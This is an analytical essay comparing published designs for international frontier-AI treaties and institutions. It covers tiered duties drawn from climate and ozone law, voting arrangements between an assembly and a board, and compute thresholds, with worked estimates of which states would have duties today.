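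The Montreal Protocol differed from Kyoto in two important ways. Every country had to reach the same end point, so those in the lighter tier got a later deadline, not an exemption. And a developing country that consumed too much of the ozone-depleting substances did not qualify for the delay, however it classified itself. The delay worked alongside other incentives, including restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty.

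Montreal's test had its own faults. Because the limit was per person, China qualified for the lighter tier even though its total consumption was among the largest in the world. In 1999 the treaty stopped using this test to admit countries to the lighter tier. Since then, countries have moved to the heavier tier by asking to, as Malta and Romania did around the time they joined the European Union.

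A graduation rule moves a state into the higher tier once it meets a set condition. For frontier AI, the condition should concern what happens on a state's territory. Suppose a treaty set a capability threshold, and a company applied to build a data centre in Brazil large enough to train models above that threshold. Brazil's duties could begin when it granted the permit, so that it would have a licensing law and inspectors before any training started. Brazil would have accepted this rule when it joined the treaty, and could not veto its move to the higher tier. The threshold should also be absolute, not per person. Under a per-person limit, India could host several frontier developers and remain in the lower tier, while a small Gulf state would move to the higher tier after building one large data centre.

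The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay would be far too long for frontier AI. A delay that began at the end of 2016 would only now be ending, and it would have covered the entire history of large language models based on the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017.

### What takes the place of historical emissions?

It makes more sense to measure a country's contribution to AI risk by what its developers are doing now than by everything they have ever done. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1900 is still warming the planet, but most old AI models add little to today's danger because developers have withdrawn them or better ones have replaced them. Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to past emissions, since their developers cannot recall the copies. Even so, the danger they add usually shrinks as defences improve and stronger models appear.

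This removes the most bitter argument in climate policy, but states could still disagree about what to measure. By the UN scientific panel's figures, the United States leads China by much more in computing power than in notable models. If the two shared the cost of an international testing body by contribution, the choice of measure would greatly affect how much each paid.

### Can a duty rest on harm that has not happened?

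Much of the concern about frontier AI is about accidents that nobody has seen, such as a developer permanently losing control of a system. International law does not require a state to wait for the damage. The International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies where "no harm has yet been caused" but a risk of it exists. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care a state must take. Someone could extend this to AI as follows:

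1. A state must take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states.
2. This duty begins when there is a significant risk, before any harm occurs.
3. Frontier AI development creates a significant risk to other states.
4. States that host it therefore already owe other states reasonable care.

Premise 1 is secure for environmental harm but less so for other kinds. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 gives it some support beyond pollution, because the International Court of Justice said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. However, the word "knowingly" would make this rule hard to apply to a government that had no idea what its developers' systems were doing.

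Whether premise 3 holds depends on the risk. Breaches like the one at Australia's Medicare portal are easy to foresee because they have already happened. Loss of control is more disputed, and the Court set a strict standard for climate change partly because science had established that risk beyond dispute. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk (2025)* argues that states must regulate AI even without certainty or scientific consensus about the threat. It also rejects the excuse that a system was too complex for its designers to predict, arguing that designers who go ahead despite a grave risk they cannot measure should bear more responsibility for the outcome.

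This seems right where the possible harm is very large, but it doesn't settle how much a state has to do. Reasonable care only requires a government to try to prevent harm, so it could meet that duty and still suffer an accident. A treaty would be useful mainly because it could replace this vague standard with specific requirements, such as tests before release and a deadline for warning other countries.

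### Does the duty fall on the state or the developer?

The duty falls on both states and developers, under different laws. The Court's standard requires a state to pass suitable rules, enforce them, and supervise private companies as well as public bodies. Developers owe their duties to the government that regulates them, and perhaps also to victims who sue.

An AI treaty could require its members to pass strict liability laws, which would make companies pay for harm they cause even if the victim can't prove carelessness. Many countries already have such laws for hazardous activities. This may seem fairer, since the company took the risk and stands to make the profit. Environmental law has a similar "polluter pays" principle, but the International Court of Justice noted that the climate treaties do not contain it and that it does not apply directly between states unless a treaty says so.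 Strict liability would help with harms on the scale of a data breach, but it could not replace supervision, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

### Who applies the principle to AI?

Few authors seem to have applied the climate principle to AI by name, and fewer still to safety duties. The clearest case is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from an expert programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme. The paper proposes to assign obligations by development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation", and cites as precedents the climate principle and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing and governing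 the risks of frontier models, while affected parties would have supervisory rights.

This is very close to a tiered design, but the proposal leaves out most of what would make it work. It doesn't set a threshold, name the states in each tier or define what a supervisory right allows anyone to do. China's position is also unclear, because its technological capacity would put it in the top tier, but it could claim lighter duties based on its level of development. US negotiators would surely ask about this first.

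Other uses of the principle have been about development. In December 2025, the Group of 77 and China complained that a UN declaration on digital policy had left it out and so overlooked disparities in countries' capacities and resources, as Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) reports. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities*, a session description from July 2026, took up the complaint and asked how the principle might apply to digital cooperation, including AI, though it conceded that for now this "may just be an analogy". Its historical concern is that digital technology developed in ways that shut poorer countries out of the benefits. That is a reason to share technology and money, but it has little bearing on who should test a frontier model.

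In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio borrows from climate policy. She proposes evolving commitments backed by independent testing, incident reporting and consequences for governments that ignore them. Developing countries would have a voice, but she does not use the principle of giving different states different duties. Her stricter rules would apply to frontier models, so in practice most of the burden would fall on the countries that build them.

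### How far does the comparison with climate hold?

Every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a few develop frontier AI. The International Court of Justice distinguished climate change from ordinary cross-border harm because climate change results from activities in all states. Frontier AI looks more like the Trail Smelter case, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged land in the United States and a tribunal held in 1941 that no state may allow its territory to be used in this way. This makes heavier duties for states with frontier developers easier to defend, because they would be answering for what happens in their own territory and no theory of shared burdens would be needed. It also weakens the claim that responsibility is "common", since most states would have little to do. These states could still promise to report AI incidents, act against criminals who misuse models from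 their territory, and take on the full duties if a frontier developer arrived.

A more serious problem is that climate policy divides up a quantity, so if one country cuts its emissions by less, another can make up the difference by cutting more. Safety standards do not work this way, because extra testing in California does not make an untested model in another country any safer. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* warns that a regulatory gap in a single country could become a risk to the whole world, yet it also calls for obligations to vary with development level. These positions are compatible only if the safety standard is the same wherever frontier development takes place, and development level affects only who pays and how much help each country gets.

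Kyoto's exemption was also meant to leave poor countries room to grow, and some governments will want the same for AI. They can fairly object that latecomers would face rules the leaders avoided at the same stage. But a looser standard for latecomers would be dangerous, above all for their own people. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's would be a better answer. It could pay for a new host's inspectors and testing, and for experts in countries that will never host a frontier developer, so that those countries can understand what the capability holders report.

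## Which published designs pair an assembly of all states with a smaller board?

Only one published proposal seems to describe both an assembly of all member states and a smaller board in any detail. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) sets out this design, which was made for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on AI risk. It is not quite a tiered design, because its main duty falls on every member. Another proposal has both organs but does not say what power one would have over the other. The rest have only a board, only an assembly, or no organs yet.

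LawAI's *International AI Institutions* reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposed treaties from the campaign group PauseAI, from Tolga Bilge, and from Miotti and Wasil, each of which would set up an international AI body. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, argues for an international body led by the European Union. Describing what a new body should do is easier than specifying which members could outvote others.

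### An assembly that elects the board

Christoph's organisation would work under the United Nations and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at many kinds of intellectual task. Its General Assembly would include every member state, companies and civil society groups. The Assembly would set the organisation's direction, approve its budget, elect the Executive Council and ratify major policy decisions.

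The board, called the Executive Council, would consist of leading AI states, company leaders and rotating members from other regions, all serving three-year terms. It would run the organisation and enforce its rules, deciding by a qualified majority (a set share of the votes above half) so that no member has a veto.

The plan also has two expert bodies. An Ethics and Equity Commission would write ethical guidelines and plan how to share the benefits of AGI. A Scientific Advisory Board would review and approve research proposals, so scientists rather than governments would decide whether a project may go ahead, which is arguably the most important decision of all.

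A state's votes in the Assembly depend on its tier. States with advanced AI get 100 base votes each, a middle tier gets 50 each and the rest get 25 each. Companies and civil society share 200 votes. States in the top tier also get extra votes for their technological contributions, and those in the middle tier get extra votes for population. Critical decisions need two-thirds of all votes.

Suppose all 193 UN members joined, with the United States and China in the top tier, 20 states in the middle and 171 at the bottom. Counting base votes alone, the bottom tier would have 4,275 of the 5,675 votes, or 75%, and could take any critical decision by itself. To block one together, the United States and China would each need about 1,270 extra votes, more than twelve times each country's base votes, even if the middle tier got no extra votes. Christoph's account of the voting system does not include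 the number of extra votes, so it is impossible to tell who would control the Assembly.

Another rule limits any member or coalition to 40% of the voting power. If "coalition" meant any group that votes the same way, no proposal could reach a simple majority. The rule must therefore apply to declared blocs, and governments could avoid it by voting together without declaring a bloc.

The Assembly would have substantial power over the Council. The Council could not adopt a major policy alone, and its members would need the Assembly's votes to win a second term. But the extent of this power depends heavily on which policies count as major, and the functions Christoph lists do not include removing a Council member or reversing an enforcement decision.

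The main duty is a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised AGI development, which every member must enforce at home. Large computing facilities would need licences. A state with no such facilities would have little to do, so in practice the burden would resemble that of a tiered design. Enforcement is a weak point. Christoph allows no veto in the Executive Council but expects the UN Security Council to support action against states that break the rules. The United States and China, the two states that matter most, could each veto that support.

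Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, also proposes a body that pairs the two organs in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). It would have a governing council and plenary organs in which states have equal votes, which Huang hopes would give the Global South leverage. A separate advisory council would give an equal voice to affected communities, developers and governments. States would start with a framework convention and add protocols containing specific duties as they agreed on them. One protocol would create a facility for evaluating frontier models, with its own voting rules.

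This could become a tiered design if most states joined only the convention and capability holders also joined the protocol on frontier models, although Huang does not suggest it. Huang also does not explain how states would fill the seats on the governing council, or what the plenary could do if it disagreed with the council. The evaluation facility would answer to the council, so unless the council answers to the plenary, equal votes in the plenary would give the Global South little influence over frontier AI.

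### An agency that does not yet have organs

On 6 July 2026, the day the UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, called for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, both contributed to the work of the UN's advisory body on AI. Their agency would support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting, help governments build the capacity to regulate, and let them share information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model.

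They want it to be "globally representative", but do not say what organs it would have, how states would vote or what an assembly could do. They think a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies could start the work without waiting for everyone or letting the United States and China hold it up. They name Britain, France, Singapore, India and the Gulf states among the possible founders.

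If an agency started this way, its founders would write the voting rules, and states that joined later would probably have to accept them. The article does not discuss this drawback. An agency without the United States and China would also have no legal power over most frontier developers, so at first it could do little more than set standards and gather evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similarly gradual, five-phase path to an agency. National AI safety institutes would begin by testing models, and trial inspections of data centres would come only in the last phase.

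An earlier paper by Chesterman (2021) gives some idea of what the organs might look like. It used the IAEA as a model and noted that its Board of Governors, which meets five times a year, oversees operations, appoints the head and judges whether members are complying. In most international organisations, the assembly of all members has a larger role in these matters. Chesterman thought the board's larger role had made the IAEA more effective.

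The paper also observed that governments are wary of sharing sensitive information in bodies with universal membership. This is a good argument for a small board, since no government will want to describe the weaknesses of its companies' models to 193 delegations. But an agency designed this way would have a fairly weak assembly, which would do little to address the complaint in the 2026 article that many states will import rules "with no voice in their making."

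### Votes that follow companies or money

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes a forum without an assembly of all states. Its members would be the G20, any other state where a developer above a certain computing threshold has its headquarters, and those developers themselves. A state that later came to host such a developer would also join. Academics and civil society would only advise.

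Governments together would have twice as many votes as companies. Each government would get at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many qualifying companies were in its jurisdiction. Governments would pay most of the budget, in proportion to their votes, and companies would pay the rest according to their market value.

A country with many developers would therefore gain twice, because its government would get more votes and its companies would vote as well. If six of the ten qualifying companies were American and each had one vote, those companies would have 20% of all the votes and the US government up to another 40%. The minimum of one vote for every state would lower the US government's share somewhat. The formula also counts companies regardless of size, so a government could gain votes if one of its developers split in two.

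The forum would create no binding duties. SCSP ruled out a treaty because it expected ratification to be difficult and international institutions to meet scepticism. Members would agree on standards for national regulators to adopt, and review each other's regulators. A government that ignored the standards might lose investment. Outside the G20, a state without a large developer would have no vote, though African states might have some influence through the African Union, which joined the G20 in 2023. SCSP wanted China to take part, partly to stop it from gathering other states under rival rules, but China has since founded its own body.

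*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that a group of governments build AGI together, with votes tied to money. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they used the system.

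The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23% would be for sale. The only political organ would be a board of governors, with a seat for each government that provides more than 1% of the investment.

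With 52% of the votes, the United States could take most decisions alone, since these need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes, which the founders could reach without anyone else because they would have 67% between them. Companies can buy equity but not vote. If they bought all of the 23% available to them and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or just over two-thirds, and could make major decisions alone too. Forethought's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent the United States from doing so, but the draft treaty attached to it leaves that condition out.

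The reserved 10% would give most countries little influence. Half of it would be divided equally, or about 0.03% each if 190 countries qualify, and the other half by population. It may carry no votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. It is better understood as compensation for staying out of the race. Members would need the project's approval for very large training runs, and non-members that ran them without approval would lose access to AI-related trade. Forethought concedes that the choice of founders is "unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks the likely alternative is one country deciding everything.

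### Two states decide and every party has duties

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reverses the tiered design by concentrating decisions in two states and placing duties on everyone who joins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI far more capable than people until developers can build it safely.

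The treaty has a technical body and an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspected violations and appoints the technical body's director. It can act only by consensus, and each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States and China also pay the whole regular budget.

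Parties outside the Council have no body of their own. The Council may invite some of them to debate an issue and see sensitive information, but they have no vote and no right to an invitation. Scher and colleagues model the Council on the IAEA's board but include no equivalent of the IAEA's assembly.

Every party must ban training above a fixed amount of computation, declare its large clusters of AI chips and restrict some research. Medium-sized training runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both countries, but Brazil would have no say in the rules the inspectors applied.

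Scher and colleagues would bind everyone because they think a single holdout could cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years.

They have several reasons for letting so few states decide:

- No agreement can work without the United States and China, and the two would have an outsized say whatever the text said.
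- The fewer states that must agree to a change, the faster the rules can adapt.
- The two governments do not trust each other, so each needs to be able to check compliance for itself and give up as little autonomy as possible.

They expect the Council to grow beyond two states by adding others with significant power or leverage over AI, and leave the choice of states to negotiation. They think other governments would join the treaty once they understood the danger, or in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, and that sanctions might persuade the rest. States outside the treaty could not get AI chips, so a state's consent to this arrangement would be only partly free.

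If the danger is as great as they believe, they are right to bind every state. Their reasons for excluding most states from decisions are weaker. The need for speed justifies a small Council, but an assembly that met once a year to question the Council would not delay a change to a training limit or threaten either country's veto.

Two rivals may not reach consensus quickly. In an emergency, the technical body's director can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If China objected, the old limit would then return, even if every other party wanted to keep the new one.

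### An assembly without a board

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, gives its members much more formal power. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, its founding agreement creates only two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat. The Council seeks consensus and, if it can't reach one, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Any state may apply to join.

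Eight more states joined soon after the ceremony, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). If all 37 ratify the agreement, 25 will be enough for a meeting, and 17 votes could then pass a decision. China has no veto and could be outvoted, but it will still have advantages beyond its vote, as the host and the only member with leading frontier developers.

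The agreement does not create safety duties for those developers' governments. The organisation's functions include building members' AI capacity, matching supply with demand and aligning rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks the organisation could later adopt binding principles. As long as China is the only member with leading frontier developers, it would carry most of the burden of any binding frontier safety rules. The Council could set up a board, since it can create subsidiary bodies, but the agreement does not require one.

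Governments at the UN considered but dropped a more modest assembly in 2025. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a "Plenary on AI" that would have met twice a year under the General Assembly. It would have elected ten members of the committee appointing the scientific panel and commented on the panel's work. The final resolution kept the panel and the Dialogue but not the Plenary.

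### The designs compared

| Design | Who sits in the assembly | Who sits on the board, and how it decides | Assembly's power over the board | Who has binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | All member states, companies and civil society, with votes by tier | Leading AI states, companies and rotating members; qualified majority | Elects it, approves the budget and ratifies major policy | Every member |
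| Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog | All member states, with equal votes | A governing council; seats and voting rule not specified | Not specified | Parties to each protocol |
| Chesterman and Hall | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| SCSP | No assembly | G20, other states with large developers, and the developers; votes follow the number of developers | None | Nobody |
| Forethought | No assembly | Governments with over 1% of the investment; votes follow equity | None | Members; others lose AI trade if they break the training limit |
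| Scher and colleagues | No assembly | The United States and China at first; consensus | None | Every party |
| WAICO's founding agreement | All member states; consensus, then two-thirds | No board | Does not arise | No state has frontier safety duties |

Only Christoph specifies what powers an assembly would have over a separate board. WAICO's agreement is clear about its Council's powers, but there is no board for the Council to control. Huang leaves the matter vague, as do Chesterman and Hall, though they have more excuse because they are asking others to produce the design. Huang already proposes a plenary and a governing council. Without a rule connecting them, the council could ignore the plenary, much as the two-state Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues could ignore the other parties.

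## Which published designs bind only those above a capability threshold?

Most published proposals for an AI safety treaty impose duties only above some form of capability threshold, measured by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model) or demonstrated ability. The proposed levels differ enormously. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the campaigners Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start at 10²¹ operations, whereas Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, suggests 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. The lowest of these thresholds would impose duties on almost every country, while the highest might currently impose them on the United States alone, or on nobody.

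### How a threshold sorts states

A threshold puts states into tiers without naming them. The treaty attaches duties to any model above the threshold, and so to whichever state hosts the training or licenses the developer. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a company in Texas wants to train a model with three times that. The United States must then make sure the company passes the required tests. Ghana has signed the same treaty but has no such duty yet, because nobody there is planning such a run. If a frontier developer set up in Ghana, the country would take on the duty without an amendment.

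The treaty still has to say which state counts as the host. An American company might train a model in a Gulf data centre that its staff operate from California. Both governments have some power over that training run, and binding both would be sensible, since each might otherwise leave regulating it to the other.

How many countries a threshold affects depends heavily on its level. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format developers often use for training. In practice they might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At this rate a single chip would pass Miotti and Wasil's threshold in about a month, so any country with a decent computer science department could have something to supervise. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days, which few organisations can manage.

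Between these extremes, the campaigner Tolga Bilge proposes 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and PauseAI 10²⁵. Some proposals add higher levels with stricter rules. Bilge, for example, would prohibit development above 2.5 × 10²⁵, but Meta released a downloadable model above that level in July 2024.

### A narrow core, with access in return

The design in Stauffacher's paper, published by the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation in July 2026, has three layers. The first is a binding core that covers loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. This core applies only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations that have also shown capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". The second layer is voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared testing methods and a common format for incident reports. The third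 leaves everything else, including content rules and industrial policy, to national governments. The design follows the stricter regulation of banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system.

Stauffacher thinks states could accept such a narrow core because no country's development depends on being free to cause a catastrophe. He also argues that rivals can agree on rules based on what a system can do rather than who built it.

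The core comes with commitments on access. Countries that can't build frontier models would get help adapting open ones to their own languages and public services and would share regional computing centres. Development banks would fund open models as public goods, with Switzerland's Apertus as an example. Without these commitments, he expects most countries to see the treaty as an attempt by those who already have the technology to keep it for themselves.

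Most of these countries would have no duties, so it is not obvious what they would give in exchange. Presumably they would offer their support and promise to accept the duties if they ever cross the threshold. That promise could matter sooner than it seems, because a shared regional computing centre might become large enough to train a model above the threshold. The host country would then be responsible for a project that several governments had ordered.

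Read literally, the capability test would exempt every developer that merely catches up with the leader, because it covers only models well beyond the prior state of the art. If an American company trains a model far ahead of all others and a Chinese company matches it six months later, the second model is just as dangerous but would not be covered. The test would work better with a fixed description of dangerous abilities, such as being able to break into well-defended networks without human help.

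Requiring both compute and demonstrated capability also delays the duties, which may then start too late to address the risk of losing control during development. A government can estimate a training run's compute before the run begins, but nobody can demonstrate what a model does until at least part of the training is over.

The paper also does not specify what a government must do about a system above the line. Stauffacher proposes funding for officials from developing countries to attend the UN's Global Dialogue and technical standards bodies, which would strengthen their voice, but his proposal does not include a right for them to review the capability holders.

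### A treaty that allows development on conditions

The conditional AI safety treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, is much clearer about duties. It leaves the threshold's level open. Above it, a developer may continue only as long as government AI safety institutes are satisfied that the risk is acceptable. The procedure would be roughly this:

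1. A developer plans a model above the threshold.
2. Safety institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
4. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the states that are parties to the treaty must make sure that development pauses.

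The rules would ideally cover both military and civilian models. Unlike some proposals, they make no exception for an international laboratory. Scholefield and her co-authors think the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

Some duties would apply even in states where nobody trains a frontier model, such as those that rent out computing power. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers use, and authorities would track chip sales and shipments. Without these records, a government might not notice that a training run had crossed the threshold.

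The treaty's weakness is that countries may have to accept other countries' test results for the most sensitive parts of a model. According to the accompanying review, an institute may be able to test those parts only when the developer is in its own jurisdiction. American officials would then in effect decide whether an American model was safe enough for Brazil. Brazil would have no formal part in the decision, since the proposal has no assembly and gives power to the institutes. Regional institutes, which some researchers recommend for countries without their own, might give those countries at least some ability to question a result.

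### Which states would have duties today?

Public information gives only a partial answer because developers rarely publish the compute behind their newest models. For a language model, a common estimate is

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. It also leaves out training after the main run, so it tends to give a low figure.

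Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The United States therefore had a model above 10²⁵ operations more than two years ago. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that another American company, xAI, had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4.

China's position is less certain. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 took slightly fewer. Alibaba says Qwen3-Max has over a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but has not published how many parameters it uses per token. It is quite plausible that the model uses the 46 billion needed to pass 10²⁵ operations, but not that it uses the more than 460 billion needed to pass 10²⁶.

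France probably qualifies at the lowest of the three levels. Mistral Large 2, from 2024, has 123 billion parameters, and its training would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP if Mistral used more than about 13.6 trillion tokens, which is fewer than Meta used for Llama. Britain might also qualify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but that depends on whether a treaty goes by the location of the company, its staff or its chips.

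| Threshold | H100 chips needed for a 90-day run | States that would probably have duties |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | The United States, almost certainly China, probably France |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | The United States, possibly China |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | Possibly the United States |

The last row is based on hardware. In 2025 xAI had a cluster of about 200,000 chips. If they all performed like H100s, they would have reached 10²⁷ operations in about five months, and American companies have built larger clusters since. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, according to UN telecommunications agency figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). None of the three levels would impose duties on those countries today.

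These estimates are a problem for Stauffacher's proposal. At a threshold of 10²⁶, China might have no duties at all, and the US government would be very unlikely to accept rules that bound its own companies but not their main competitors. China has enough hardware for a training run of that size and may have done one without publishing the figures, but a treaty can't be based on that possibility. A threshold of 10²⁵ would be much more likely to bind both countries, though it would also cover models well behind the frontier, including Llama 3.1, which anyone has been able to download since 2024.

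More states could cross the capability threshold by working together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that middle powers could build competitive frontier models by pooling computing power, data and talent. By itself, the European Union has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Why compute is a weakening measure

Compute is a popular measure because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because it depends on chips that a handful of companies make and that governments can track. But the link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern, and it shifts as developers find better methods.

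Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. A treaty that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ would soon fail to cover models as dangerous as those it was written for.

There is also disagreement about what a threshold should count. One that counts only the main training run misses other sources of capability. Developers now improve models considerably after that run, and a model can often do better with more computation while answering. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers at a fraction of the original cost. Stauffacher adds that capable models increasingly run on local devices, outside the big data centres that governments find easiest to watch.

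Other possible thresholds are harder to apply. The number of parameters is harder to monitor than compute, and there is no standard measure of data quality. Testing a model's abilities directly is more relevant, but the science is immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* summarises Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute has also warned that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

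It therefore seems best to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which duties follow. A model that shows dangerous abilities should come under the rules even if its compute is below the threshold. Stauffacher requires both high compute and dangerous abilities, but under this approach either would be enough.

Lowering the threshold as methods improve would keep dangerous models within the rules, but the treaty would gradually come to bind more than a few states. At a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, 320 chips could exceed the limit in 90 days, and dozens of countries could have supervisory duties. This would be appropriate if models at that level were dangerous, but many of these governments would need help to carry out those duties.

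### Who would revise it?

Whoever revises the threshold partly decides which states have duties. Stauffacher would give the task to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on a fixed schedule. The panel has members from every region and is hard to accuse of working for the developers, but it does not recommend policy, so the General Assembly would have to change the panel's mandate. An annual assessment might also be too slow, since Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, argue for revisions as often as every couple of months.

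Under the conditional treaty, safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. They can work faster and know the models better. But most states don't have one, so most of the Global South would have no part in choosing it. The review lists institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, while in China five institutions share the role.

Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. This gives every party a voice, but capability holders may refuse to join if other states can vote to increase their duties. As a compromise, all parties could agree on a range in advance, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and let the institutes move the threshold within it. Other states would then have helped to set the range, and capability holders would have consented to all of it. The panel could publish the evidence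 so that states without an institute could object to a bad decision.

### A general treaty with optional protocols

A framework convention like Huang's can also create tiers if only capability holders join its protocol on frontier models. Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that framework conventions usually set objectives, contain general commitments, and create a conference of the parties and a secretariat.

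The conference is the main attraction for other states. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer's point that a standing body limits governments' freedom to choose whom they negotiate with on each issue. A state such as Kenya would have a right to take part in later negotiations on AI without an invitation. A single convention might also stop the United States and China from building rival treaty systems.

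But a state can join a convention and stay out of its protocols. The United States joined the UN climate convention and never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Under the climate convention, only a protocol's parties make decisions about it. If an AI convention copied this rule and only capability holders joined the frontier protocol, the remaining states would lose their vote on the subject that worries them most. Developing countries avoided this under Kyoto because they joined the protocol without emission targets. A frontier protocol could similarly admit every state but impose duties only on those above a capability threshold.

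Delay is a serious risk. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention did, and the biosafety protocol to the biodiversity convention took ten. Long delays are not inevitable, since the Montreal Protocol followed its parent convention by only four months. But Villalobos and Maas doubt that the world can risk starting with vague obligations on AI. They prefer a hybrid that sets specific duties and verification from the start wherever states already agree, and lists further protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set deadlines. They would also reward states that comply by giving them access to markets and to some of AI's benefits.

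Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed a related structure in January 2026. Their Global AI Governance Roadmap would be one instrument with six annexes, on subjects from frontier models to public-sector AI. The first annex would create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories, basic transparency requirements and thresholds for disclosure. The UN panel would develop it with national regulators. They envisage a process of about two years that ends with a text for the General Assembly.

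Such an annex could create tiers if its disclosure duties applied only above a high threshold and governments made them legally binding. But both this plan and Stauffacher's rely on states reaching an agreement in the UN's Global Dialogue, so the General Assembly would first have to let the Dialogue negotiate a text or move the negotiations elsewhere.

### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. It asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It also asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and make sure that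 countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

The call creates no duties and leaves open the main questions about the institution, including how to measure capability and which states would attend the meetings. The meetings would amount to a right of review if every state could attend and question the government responsible for the model, but would be closer to a club if only capability holders attended.

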